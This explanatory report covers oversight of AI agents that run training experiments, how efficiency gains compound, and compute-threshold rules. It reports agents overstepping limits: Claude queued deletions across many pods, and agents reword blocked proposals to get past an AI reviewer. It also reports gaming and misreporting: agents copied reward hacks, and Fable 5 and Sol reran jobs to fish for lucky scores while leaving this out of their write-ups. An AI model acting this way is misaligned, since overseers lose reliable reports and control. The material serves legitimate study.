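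An agent could reduce the waiting by submitting a long list of experiments in the evening for a person to approve all at once. This works for a sweep, but less well for research in which each result suggests the next experiment. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas beforehand, and the agents then made much slower progress than they did with loosely described directions. Many of the ideas sounded principled but did not work, and the agents used compute on them that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results.

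A fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and training also did worse than no prescribed workflow. Agents following the sequence started full training before they had checked the assumption behind an idea, whereas agents without a set workflow first ran a quick test that used little compute. Wen and colleagues present both findings as lessons from development that they did not test at full scale. If the findings hold up, a rule that requires a complete proposal before any training could lead to fewer quick tests and more failed full training runs.

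Delay slows a single campaign more than it slows the company as a whole, because chips waiting for one project can work on another. This happened at OpenAI in August 2026, when the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed. Increased use by other models made up about 85% of the drop. An approval queue might have a similar effect, as researchers move to experiments they can start without approval.

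All this assumes that the speed is worth keeping, but some people in the industry would welcome a delay. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that when OpenAI published its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Someone who shares that view might accept a rule that cuts an agent from 288 runs a day to 32. However, this would be a strange way to slow down, because it would hold back a seventeen-cent test far more than a week-long run on 2,000 chips.

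### AI reviewers as approvers

Another AI system could approve runs if people are too slow and tire too easily. The automated check in Claude Code, for example, reads each action the agent proposes and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed at systems outside the user's own. In the study with planted commands, it blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and let through only six that testers blocked.

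Anthropic also uses the check internally. In one session, it flagged Claude's commands before they ran. Claude had tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips.

Such a reviewer could make human review manageable by passing on only the doubtful cases. Suppose that 10 of a day's 1,000 proposed runs are harmful, and that an AI reviewer catches 89% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It would let about one harmful run through and send about 58 proposals to human reviewers. At ten minutes each, those would take just under ten hours to review, which two people could comfortably manage in a day.

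The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a refused agent gives up. If the agent rewords the proposal and tries again, and the reviewer has an independent 11% chance of missing the problem each time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is approved is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. Claude Code limits such retries by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, if the agent can't make progress. With three attempts, the chance that at least one is approved is about 30%.

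Judging research is also much harder than checking for destructive commands. A check can stop an agent from deleting someone else's training job, but that doesn't establish whether a new reward signal encourages honesty or whether an impressive score comes from a leak in the test data. Anthropic's automated code reviewer comes closer to this kind of judgement, since it looks for bugs and security flaws in every proposed change to the company's code. When Anthropic ran it on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which makes it a useful addition to human review but not a replacement for it. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes actions, such as changes to production infrastructure.

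Even a reviewer that almost never makes a mistake may fail to contain bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass only by writing code aimed at that test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

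In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In a further experiment, Vaid put an AI reviewer in charge of acceptance. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat themselves, though it was labelled as rejected in nearly every case. The rejected code had stayed in the record as a working example that other agents could find.

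This complicates research campaigns, which are productive partly because agents share records. Wen and colleagues found that their agents did best when each had a local copy of all the others' findings. A developer could hide rejected work from the agents, but then they would keep repeating one another's failures.

Correcting a wrong approval afterwards also had a limited effect. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Telling agents how acceptance worked was enough to cause cheating even without an example, so an automated approver with a known rule gives agents a target. Among single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left that sentence out.

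Warnings and fresh starts both reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when a teammate had cheated and nobody objected. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but most of this effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

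The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did. These results are a reason for developers to test the specific agents they use, in groups, rather than trust one company's models in general.

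The study is limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and the agents were not running training experiments. But the campaign at Anthropic suggests that agents doing real research can come up with the first cheat on their own.

A company that hands approval to an AI reviewer also gives up part of what made approval of the large run meaningful, because no named person decides on each run. People can still choose what the reviewer must refuse, which cases it passes to a person and how many attempts an agent gets. In doing so they give standing permission, which is approval given once for a whole class of runs within stated limits. They are responsible for those limits even though they haven't seen the runs.

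## How gains from small experiments add up

Human review of an agent's five-minute tests matters mainly because the results accumulate. An automated researcher keeps the changes that work and starts its next test from the improved version, so small gains multiply. In theory, seventy changes that each make training 1% more efficient are equivalent to doubling training compute. Real experiments fall short of this because gains overlap, some disappear in larger models, and some were only luck.

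### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose a developer adopts n changes and each raises the efficiency of training by a fraction g. Suppose also that the changes are independent, meaning that each gives the same percentage gain whatever else is in the recipe. Total efficiency, relative to the recipe before any of the changes, is then:

A = (1 + g)^n

A also converts physical compute into effective compute. For g = 0.01 and n = 70, A = 1.01^70 ≈ 2.0, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model that would have needed about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the old recipe. Adding the gains instead of multiplying them would give 1.7. The difference grows quickly with n. For 700 such changes, multiplying the gains gives about 1,060, while adding them gives only 8.

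Real gains vary in size, and the general formula multiplies them all:

A = (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ)

A single change that doubles efficiency is worth as much as all seventy 1% gains. A reviewer would probably notice that change but could easily overlook a 1% gain, which may be smaller than the random variation between two runs of the same code.

If only half of each gain survives in a large model, seventy changes multiply efficiency by 1.005^70 ≈ 1.4. If half of the changes fail completely and the rest keep their full effect, the result is also about 1.4 (1.01^35). In either case, the developer would need roughly 140 changes to double efficiency. That is a lot of work for a human team, but much less of an obstacle for agents that run hundreds of tests a day.

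Many small gains can add up to a large one. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Training became 31 times as fast, although the average record beat the previous one by about 4.6%. The contestants were optimising one small model for one target, so a frontier recipe is unlikely to improve by the same factor.

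### Karpathy's 700 experiments

Karpathy used autoresearch, which he released in March 2026, to run the best-known test of whether an agent can accumulate gains by itself. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces a chart of one session in which the agent ran 83 five-minute experiments and kept 15 changes. Most of these changes adjusted settings. For example, the agent halved the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates to its weights) so that the model made more updates in five minutes.

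The better-known figures come from a longer session on nanochat, the larger project from which Karpathy extracted autoresearch. Kahn reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. A single chip can finish only 576 five-minute runs in that time, so Karpathy must have used more hardware or shorter runs. Tan mentions a version running on eight H100 chips.

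No person approved the individual runs. Karpathy instructed the agent not to pause. According to a guide by the software vendor Verdent, he also told it to reject a tiny gain that makes the code ugly and to accept any deletion that leaves performance unchanged. This is a sensible precaution when changes pile up, because someone may later have to work out what the code does.

Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent had worked on a version of nanochat with 12 layers, and the changes still helped with 24. They reduced the "time to GPT-2" from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The nanochat *Leaderboard* defines this as the time eight H100s need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combined score from 22 tests.

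Together, the 20 changes cut the time by 11%, which is a 12% increase in speed, or about 0.6% per change. If the session used eight chips throughout, it took 384 chip-hours, which would cost $768 at the illustrative $2 per chip-hour. Saving 11% on a $480 million pretraining run would be worth more than $50 million. Nobody has shown that these changes would help a model of that size, but the potential return explains why developers want to run such searches.

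Karpathy later reported a second round that cut the time further, to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun's code, and some of the improvements were new pieces of architecture. The first round multiplied speed by 1.12 and the second by 1.09. At a constant 12% per round, speed would double in six rounds, or about twelve days if each round took two days. But if each round gained three-quarters as much as the one before, which is roughly what happened here, speed would level off at about 1.6 times its original value. Two rounds are too few to choose between these projections, especially since Karpathy pointed the agent to a new source of ideas between them.

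### What discoveries cost and what they are worth

Past innovations in pretraining often needed little compute to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments described in the paper that introduced it.

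The experiments behind the Transformer, the architecture of almost all current language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fiftieth of a one-day ablation on 64 chips. A method for removing duplicate lines from web data, similar to the filter for near-copies, used 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly more than one such ablation. The most compute-intensive innovation in the catalogue, training models to predict several tokens at once, used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 0.1% of a frontier pretraining run.

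Barnett then calculated that researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, because they do the same mathematics faster and an engineer can check them with a few steps of training. Barnett's compute limit covers the total for all the experiments behind an innovation, so the same limit on each run would have stopped even fewer innovations.

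These figures leave out unpublished failed experiments, and often later tests of whether an idea works in large models, but researchers under a tight limit would presumably waste less compute. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks a limit at that level might slow progress.

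Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that pretraining methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without particular innovations. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, such as better data, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

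Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing progress to changes whose benefit grows with compute. In the scaling law L(C) = L₀ + k × C^(−b), lowering only k saves the same percentage of compute at every size, while raising b saves a larger percentage as the model gets better. They measured b at 0.067 for the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, and at 0.093 for the Transformer.

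To halve the gap above L₀, an LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067) ≈ 31,000 times as much compute, and a Transformer needs 2^(1/0.093) ≈ 1,700 times as much. Each halving therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 18. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

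The other change of this sort was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct progress by a factor of 3,360 at 2023 compute levels. The new rule and the move to Transformers account for 88% of that progress on a logarithmic scale, which is the usual scale for gains that multiply. All the other changes together contributed a factor of only 2.6.

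The exact numbers are uncertain because the models had at most 29 million weights and the 2023 figures extrapolate far beyond them. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 under the more stable of their two methods. Most of the progress still came from the same two changes.

Barnett's results suggest that limits on experiments would do little to slow progress, while those of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that progress depends heavily on large amounts of compute. The Transformer shows how both can be right. Researchers could have discovered it under a limit on experiments, but would have lost most of its value if the largest runs had been limited. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, whereas a few very large gains account for most of the total in the other study.

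The studies are harder to reconcile on how easily researchers can recognise a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent improvements may look modest in small tests, and that some might even make small models worse. An agent that keeps only changes that help within five minutes would discard those. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that such ideas become easier to spot as experiments grow. It argues that if nobody had yet discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it.

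Small experiments are therefore better suited to finding gains that stay the same at every size. Past gains of this kind have been modest compared with the Transformer's, but doubling efficiency would still matter commercially. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, doubling efficiency equals about six months of growth in compute, and a 1.4-fold gain equals about three months.

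### Overlapping gains

The compounding formula assumes that changes are independent, and they often aren't. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four features of a modern Transformer, separately and together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version is 3.55 times as efficient as the old one, but the measured figure was only 1.33. For all the tested changes since the LSTM, multiplying predicts a 21.7-fold efficiency gain, and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

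On a logarithmic scale, the measured totals are about 22% and 67% of the predictions. Seventy 1% gains would compound to a factor of two, but the same shortfalls would reduce that to somewhere between 1.2 and 1.6.

An automated researcher may lose less to overlap than this suggests. Gundlach and colleagues measured each feature by removing it from a finished design, and they suspect this exaggerates its contribution, much as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Karpathy's agent instead tested each change on top of those it had already kept, so each measured gain already accounted for any overlap with them.

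The discount matters more for campaigns that run in parallel. If ten agents start from the same recipe and each reports a 5% gain, several may have found the same improvement in different forms. Multiplying the gains would give 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63, but only a test of all ten changes together would give the true figure.

A change can also become harmful once later changes are added. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the AI company Prime Intellect had 18 models make 153 autonomous attempts at a version of the speedrun in which the aim is to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. It then removed components from the resulting recipes one at a time to see which were still useful. In one of Claude's recipes, removing the harmful components saved about 20 steps, an improvement of less than 1%.

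### From small models to large ones

Karpathy's batch-size change shows how a gain can depend on the length of a run. Smaller batches help a five-minute run because they let the model make more corrections in the little time it has. A run that lasts for months makes many corrections anyway, and larger batches help keep its thousands of chips busy, so the same change may do nothing for it or slow it down.

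Some effects reverse at larger scale. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering training data improves small models but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. A team testing a data filter on toy models could therefore be misled. The finding may not apply to the filter for near-copies, which could matter more in a long training run.

Small runs can also support a rule that fails at larger scales. In 2020, researchers fitted a formula for how quickly training data should grow with compute, but the rate it gave was too low. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this error wasted almost no compute at the scales the researchers had tested. The waste became large only beyond those scales, so more experiments of the same size would not have exposed the mistake. Researchers later traced the error partly to the small size of the original models.

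Many ordinary improvements, however, seem to keep their value in larger models. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed the four modern features together, b changed only from 0.093 to 0.089, so the percentage gain stayed nearly constant over the sizes they tested. Karpathy's changes still helped in a model twice as deep. Both results come from models that are very small by frontier standards, and neither can replace tests at intermediate sizes.

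There is less evidence for post-training. Forethought thinks it likely that reinforcement learning works better at larger scale, partly because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce anything. A good method would look useless if tested on a small model that never succeeds. Methods that work on small models can also fail on larger ones. One of the best methods that Anthropic's nine agents developed on small models had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.0.

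### False successes

Every score depends partly on chance. If an engineer trains the same code twice from different random starting points, the final losses differ slightly, so a change that does nothing will sometimes appear to help. Suppose an agent tries 700 useless changes and accepts any that passes a statistical test with a 5% error rate. About 35 of them (700 × 0.05) will pass, and the agent could report each one as an improvement, with a favourable graph, even though none of them helps.

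Karpathy's loop uses a different rule, which is to keep a change if it beats the current score. This sounds more lenient, but every lucky result makes the next one harder to beat. If all 700 changes are useless and each score is pure chance, the first has a one-in-two chance of beating the baseline, the second a one-in-three chance of being the best so far, and so on. The expected number of changes kept is:

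1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6

On these assumptions, luck alone would not explain 20 kept changes, though a few of them may well be useless. The rule also means that after one very lucky score, the agent will reject real improvements that are too small to beat that score.

The usual remedy is to retest the apparent successes with fresh runs. A second test at the same 5% error rate would reduce the 35 false successes to about two. Karpathy's trial on the larger model was a similar check. The agent had not used that model to choose the changes, so the 11% saving can't simply be the luckiest of 700 results. But because he applied the changes together, the trial can't show which of them helped.

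Prime Intellect built a stricter check into its speedrun. To claim a record, an agent must train its recipe eight times from fixed random starting points that it can't alter. Averaging the eight results reduces the random error to about a third of a single run's (1/√8 ≈ 0.35). A program that the agent can't change then compares the average with a target slightly harder than the official one.

Running a five-minute test eight times takes 40 minutes, so an agent that did this for every test would complete 36 experiments a day instead of 288. It can save time by running each test once and repeating only the promising ones. The reviewer then needs to know how many tests the agent ran in total, because a surprising result is much less impressive when it is the best of 700 than when it comes from a single test.

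### Tuning and invention

Agents are much better at improving a recipe step by step than at inventing a new method. Nearly all the changes on Karpathy's chart of 83 experiments were incremental, and conventional AutoML could probably have found many of them. The architectural changes in his second round went beyond tuning, although the agent had been reading other people's work for ideas.

In Prime Intellect's speedrun, Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record with about nine days of agent time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%, and the older GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench* summarises another benchmark, in which Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of the progress people had made on a task that took months. Those agents mostly tuned settings. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but both reward an agent for improving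 an existing recipe against a clear score.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which measures whether an agent can come up with a new training method as good as one that people recently published. Owen and Bye chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, as the method to match. They gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing method to beat, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

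Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training so much that the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already knew. At $2 per chip-hour, each agent's compute would cost $6,000, nearly eight times as much as an eight-chip, two-day session like Karpathy's.

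Both agents also produced false successes of the kind described above. When progress slowed, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own. Anyone relying on the write-ups would have had no reason to discount the scores.

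Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but no model matched the published result, even when Owen and Bye supplied the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. The agents evidently had trouble both coming up with ideas and implementing them.

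InnovationEval has so far tested one method in one area of training. Anthropic's campaign with nine agents and Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra both suggest that agents can do better than they did in that test. InnovationEval can't show whether the newest models now match human inventors until Owen and Bye repeat it with a method too recent to be in those models' training data.

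## What thresholds measure and what passes beneath them

No company or regulator can look closely at every training run, so most rules apply only above a threshold, a level at which approval, testing or notification is required. Whoever writes the rule has to choose a unit to measure and a quantity to measure it by. The unit might be one job, a model with all its later training, a campaign, or everything a company trains. The quantity might be physical compute, effective compute, elapsed time, performance on tests, or pretraining loss.

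A threshold rule can fail because of the unit it applies to or the quantity it measures. If the unit is too small, a developer can stay below the limit by dividing the work into pieces. If the quantity doesn't reflect better methods, the models can improve while the measurement stays the same.

### Jobs, models, campaigns and companies

Suppose any single job above 10²⁵ FLOP needs approval, and an agent runs a sweep of 1,000 training runs at 10²² FLOP each:

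1,000 × 10²² = 10²⁵ FLOP

The sweep reaches the limit, but each run uses only a thousandth of it, so none needs approval. A sweep consists of separate runs by design, so the agent hasn't evaded the rule. The sweep would take about seven million H100-hours and cost $14 million at the illustrative $2 an hour, so the finance department would probably notice it before the safety team.

A per-job limit can also miss a large model. If an engineer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later resumes from the checkpoint with another 6 × 10²⁴, the model has had 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in two jobs that were both under the limit. The same happens if pretraining takes 8 × 10²⁴ and reinforcement learning takes 4 × 10²⁴.

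Counting by model solves both of these problems because all the training of one set of weights goes into one total. It doesn't address the sweep, which produces 1,000 separate models that the agent may delete the same day. Their training isn't counted in the main model's total, even if their results determined half of its recipe.

Compute is harder to count for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Suppose a teacher model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 500 billion weights per token. Generating a trillion tokens of text, at about two operations per weight per token, takes it 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student model with 50 billion weights on that text takes another 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. The student's total is 3 × 10²³ FLOP counting only its own training, 1.3 × 10²⁴ if we add the text generation, and over 5 × 10²⁵ if we also add the teacher's training.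 Only the last figure is above the limit, but it would be odd to count all of the teacher's training toward every student, since one teacher can generate text for hundreds of them.

| Unit | Sweep | Resumed checkpoint | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Each run alone | Each part alone | Separate from pretraining | Student's training only |
| Model with later training | Each test model alone | Both parts together | Added to pretraining | Student's training, perhaps also the teacher's writing |
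| Campaign | All runs together | Both parts, if the goal is the same | Included if the goal is the same | Student's training and the teacher's writing |
| Company total | Included | Included | Included | Included, unless the teacher belongs to someone else |

A campaign limit would catch the sweep, but the company decides what counts as one campaign. It could divide "make pretraining more efficient" into ten campaigns, on data, architecture, the optimiser and so on, each with a tenth of the compute. It might well do so for ordinary organisational reasons.

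The right level for a campaign limit is also unclear. A thousand small models are much less capable than one model trained with the same total compute, so the total FLOP used in a campaign measures how much an agent has searched but is a poor measure of how dangerous the results are. Useful searches can use far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The most compute-intensive of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to develop, so a campaign limit of 10²⁵ would have missed them all.

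A company can't easily split up its total compute to stay under a threshold, except by moving work to contractors. But 100,000 busy H100s use 10²⁵ FLOP about every three days, so a company running that many would always exceed a company-wide threshold at that level, and the threshold wouldn't single anything out. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore uses the share of a company's compute that goes to each purpose.

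### Physical compute, effective compute and tests

Physical compute is the easiest quantity to use because a company can estimate it before a run starts, but it doesn't rise when the methods improve. Suppose the sweep finds changes that together make training three times as efficient, and the developer adopts them for a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

E = C × A = 4 × 10²⁴ × 3 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If a training recipe is three times as efficient as the baseline, a run that uses 40% of the limit on physical compute produces a model as good as the baseline recipe would produce with 120% of the limit. About 110 independent gains of 1% each, compounded, would be enough to triple efficiency.

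A limit on effective compute would apply to this run even if the search behind the gains had been tiny. A campaign limit depends on how much the agents searched, so it would apply to a large search in which every experiment failed. Effective compute rises only once the developer uses a successful finding to train a model.

The drawback is that somebody has to estimate A. In this example the run exceeds 10²⁵ only if A is above 2.5. If the gain was threefold on small models but only twofold at full size, E = 8 × 10²⁴ and the run is under the limit. The company that wants to start the run makes the estimate, and an outsider could check it only by repeating the experiments. The baseline also has to stay fixed, because a company that resets A to 1 with every new recipe leaves its earlier gains out of E.

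Tests of the finished model don't require this estimate, and they capture improvements from every source, including reinforcement learning and better data. The AI Futures Project suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and adding some private tests to make cheating harder. Companies might still train their models to underperform, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning a model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. A greater difficulty for prior approval is that auditors can't run these tests until a model exists.

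A rule based on elapsed time, such as one that requires fresh tests every six months, needs no measurement. It applies whether the improvement came from one large run or ten thousand small ones, and the tests fall due on the same date even if the agents achieved nothing in that time.

### How the EU and California count

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both measure physical compute and include a model's later training in the total. The EU has two thresholds. According to the European Commission's summary, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or certain other outputs. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risks, and the developer must assess and reduce them.

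The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, describe the total as covering anything meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The teacher's writing for the student model above would therefore count if the same developer produced it for that purpose.

In its July guidelines on the rules for these models, the European Commission (2025) dates a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pretraining run and treats the developer's later training as part of the same model. This deals well with resumed checkpoints and reinforcement learning. An ablation, however, comes before the lifecycle starts and trains a different model. A regulator would therefore have a hard time adding the thousand-run sweep to the main model's total, even though one could argue that an ablation is also intended to enhance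 capabilities.

The guidelines have a different rule for a company that modifies another company's model. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), that company may become the provider of a new model if it makes a "significant change". The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Four modifications of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would each fall below the threshold, although together they would use twice that much compute. The Commission judges significance case by case, so it could still decide that the series had produced a new model.

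A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. The notice includes the compute estimate and the method behind it. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before training.

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but the law's definition of a frontier model doesn't mention experiments or the generation of training data. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models when they deploy them, and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Like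 the EU's law, SB 53 requires notice and assessment but doesn't require an official to approve training runs.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on pretraining scale would miss models that improve by other routes. Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 illustrate the problem. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, includes McCandlish's clarification that this counts reinforcement learning.

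"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶. He thinks the statement probably refers to several versions of the smaller Opus. Even so, some frontier models appear to fall below a threshold meant to identify them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects per-model compute totals to leave out a growing part of the work behind AI progress. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer with no limit on its internal research might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on one model, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

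Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. That would bring more finished models under the law, but each run in the sweep would still be a thousand times too small.

### Company triggers for accumulated change

Some developers expected small improvements to add up, so they wrote rules that compare a model with an earlier one. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

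The October 2024 version kept the factor of four and lengthened the interval to six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no better way to measure the effect of those improvements. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

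Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so small improvements added up. Suppose the last fully assessed model is followed by three more, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. No single step is close to the fourfold increase that requires a new assessment, but the third model has 1.6³ ≈ 4.1 times the effective compute of the assessed one, so it needs one. This holds even if every step came from better methods and physical compute never rose.

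These triggers would therefore have caught gains that a fixed compute limit misses, as long as the company estimated A honestly. But they required tests, not approval of the experiments that produced the gains. A discovery in a small experiment also would not have counted until the developer used it in a model large enough to assess.

Fixed intervals also become less useful when research speeds up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A six-month interval chosen in 2024, when it would have let through a fall of about 0.011, could therefore let through about 0.078 in 2026, seven times as much. These figures are for pretraining, whereas Anthropic's six-month interval covered fine-tuning,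 for which OpenAI's data include no comparable measure.

Both companies later moved away from fixed multiples. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision described regular tests of its most powerful models and additional tests of any model that might be exceptionally more capable than its predecessors. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, relies on reports every three to six months that assess capabilities, threats and safeguards together. These reports can account for gains that are hard to express as a multiple. They also leave more to the company's judgement, because outsiders can more easily check whether a report came out on time than whether the company gave enough weight to the last ten thousand experiments.

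### Shared limits on pretraining loss

The newest proposal would replace compute with a measure of what training achieved. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity or, equivalently, by pretraining loss. He also published OpenAI's figures, which he acknowledged would help competitors.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's call for developers to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing them is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Several OpenAI employees later said that this was not yet a specific proposal.

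Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's scale reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. If the loss kept falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. Developers would have to agree on a limit soon for it to apply before models reach that range.

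Loss is attractive mainly because it reflects efficiency gains from any source. A developer can lower the loss by using more compute or by improving the recipe. An official who looks only at the loss doesn't need to know which happened, whether an agent or a person found the improvement, or how many experiments it took. In the earlier example of a frontier run with a forecast loss of 1.81, tripling training efficiency would lower the forecast to about 1.79 with the same physical compute.

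That example also shows how precise the measurement has to be, since a threefold gain changes the loss by less than 0.02.

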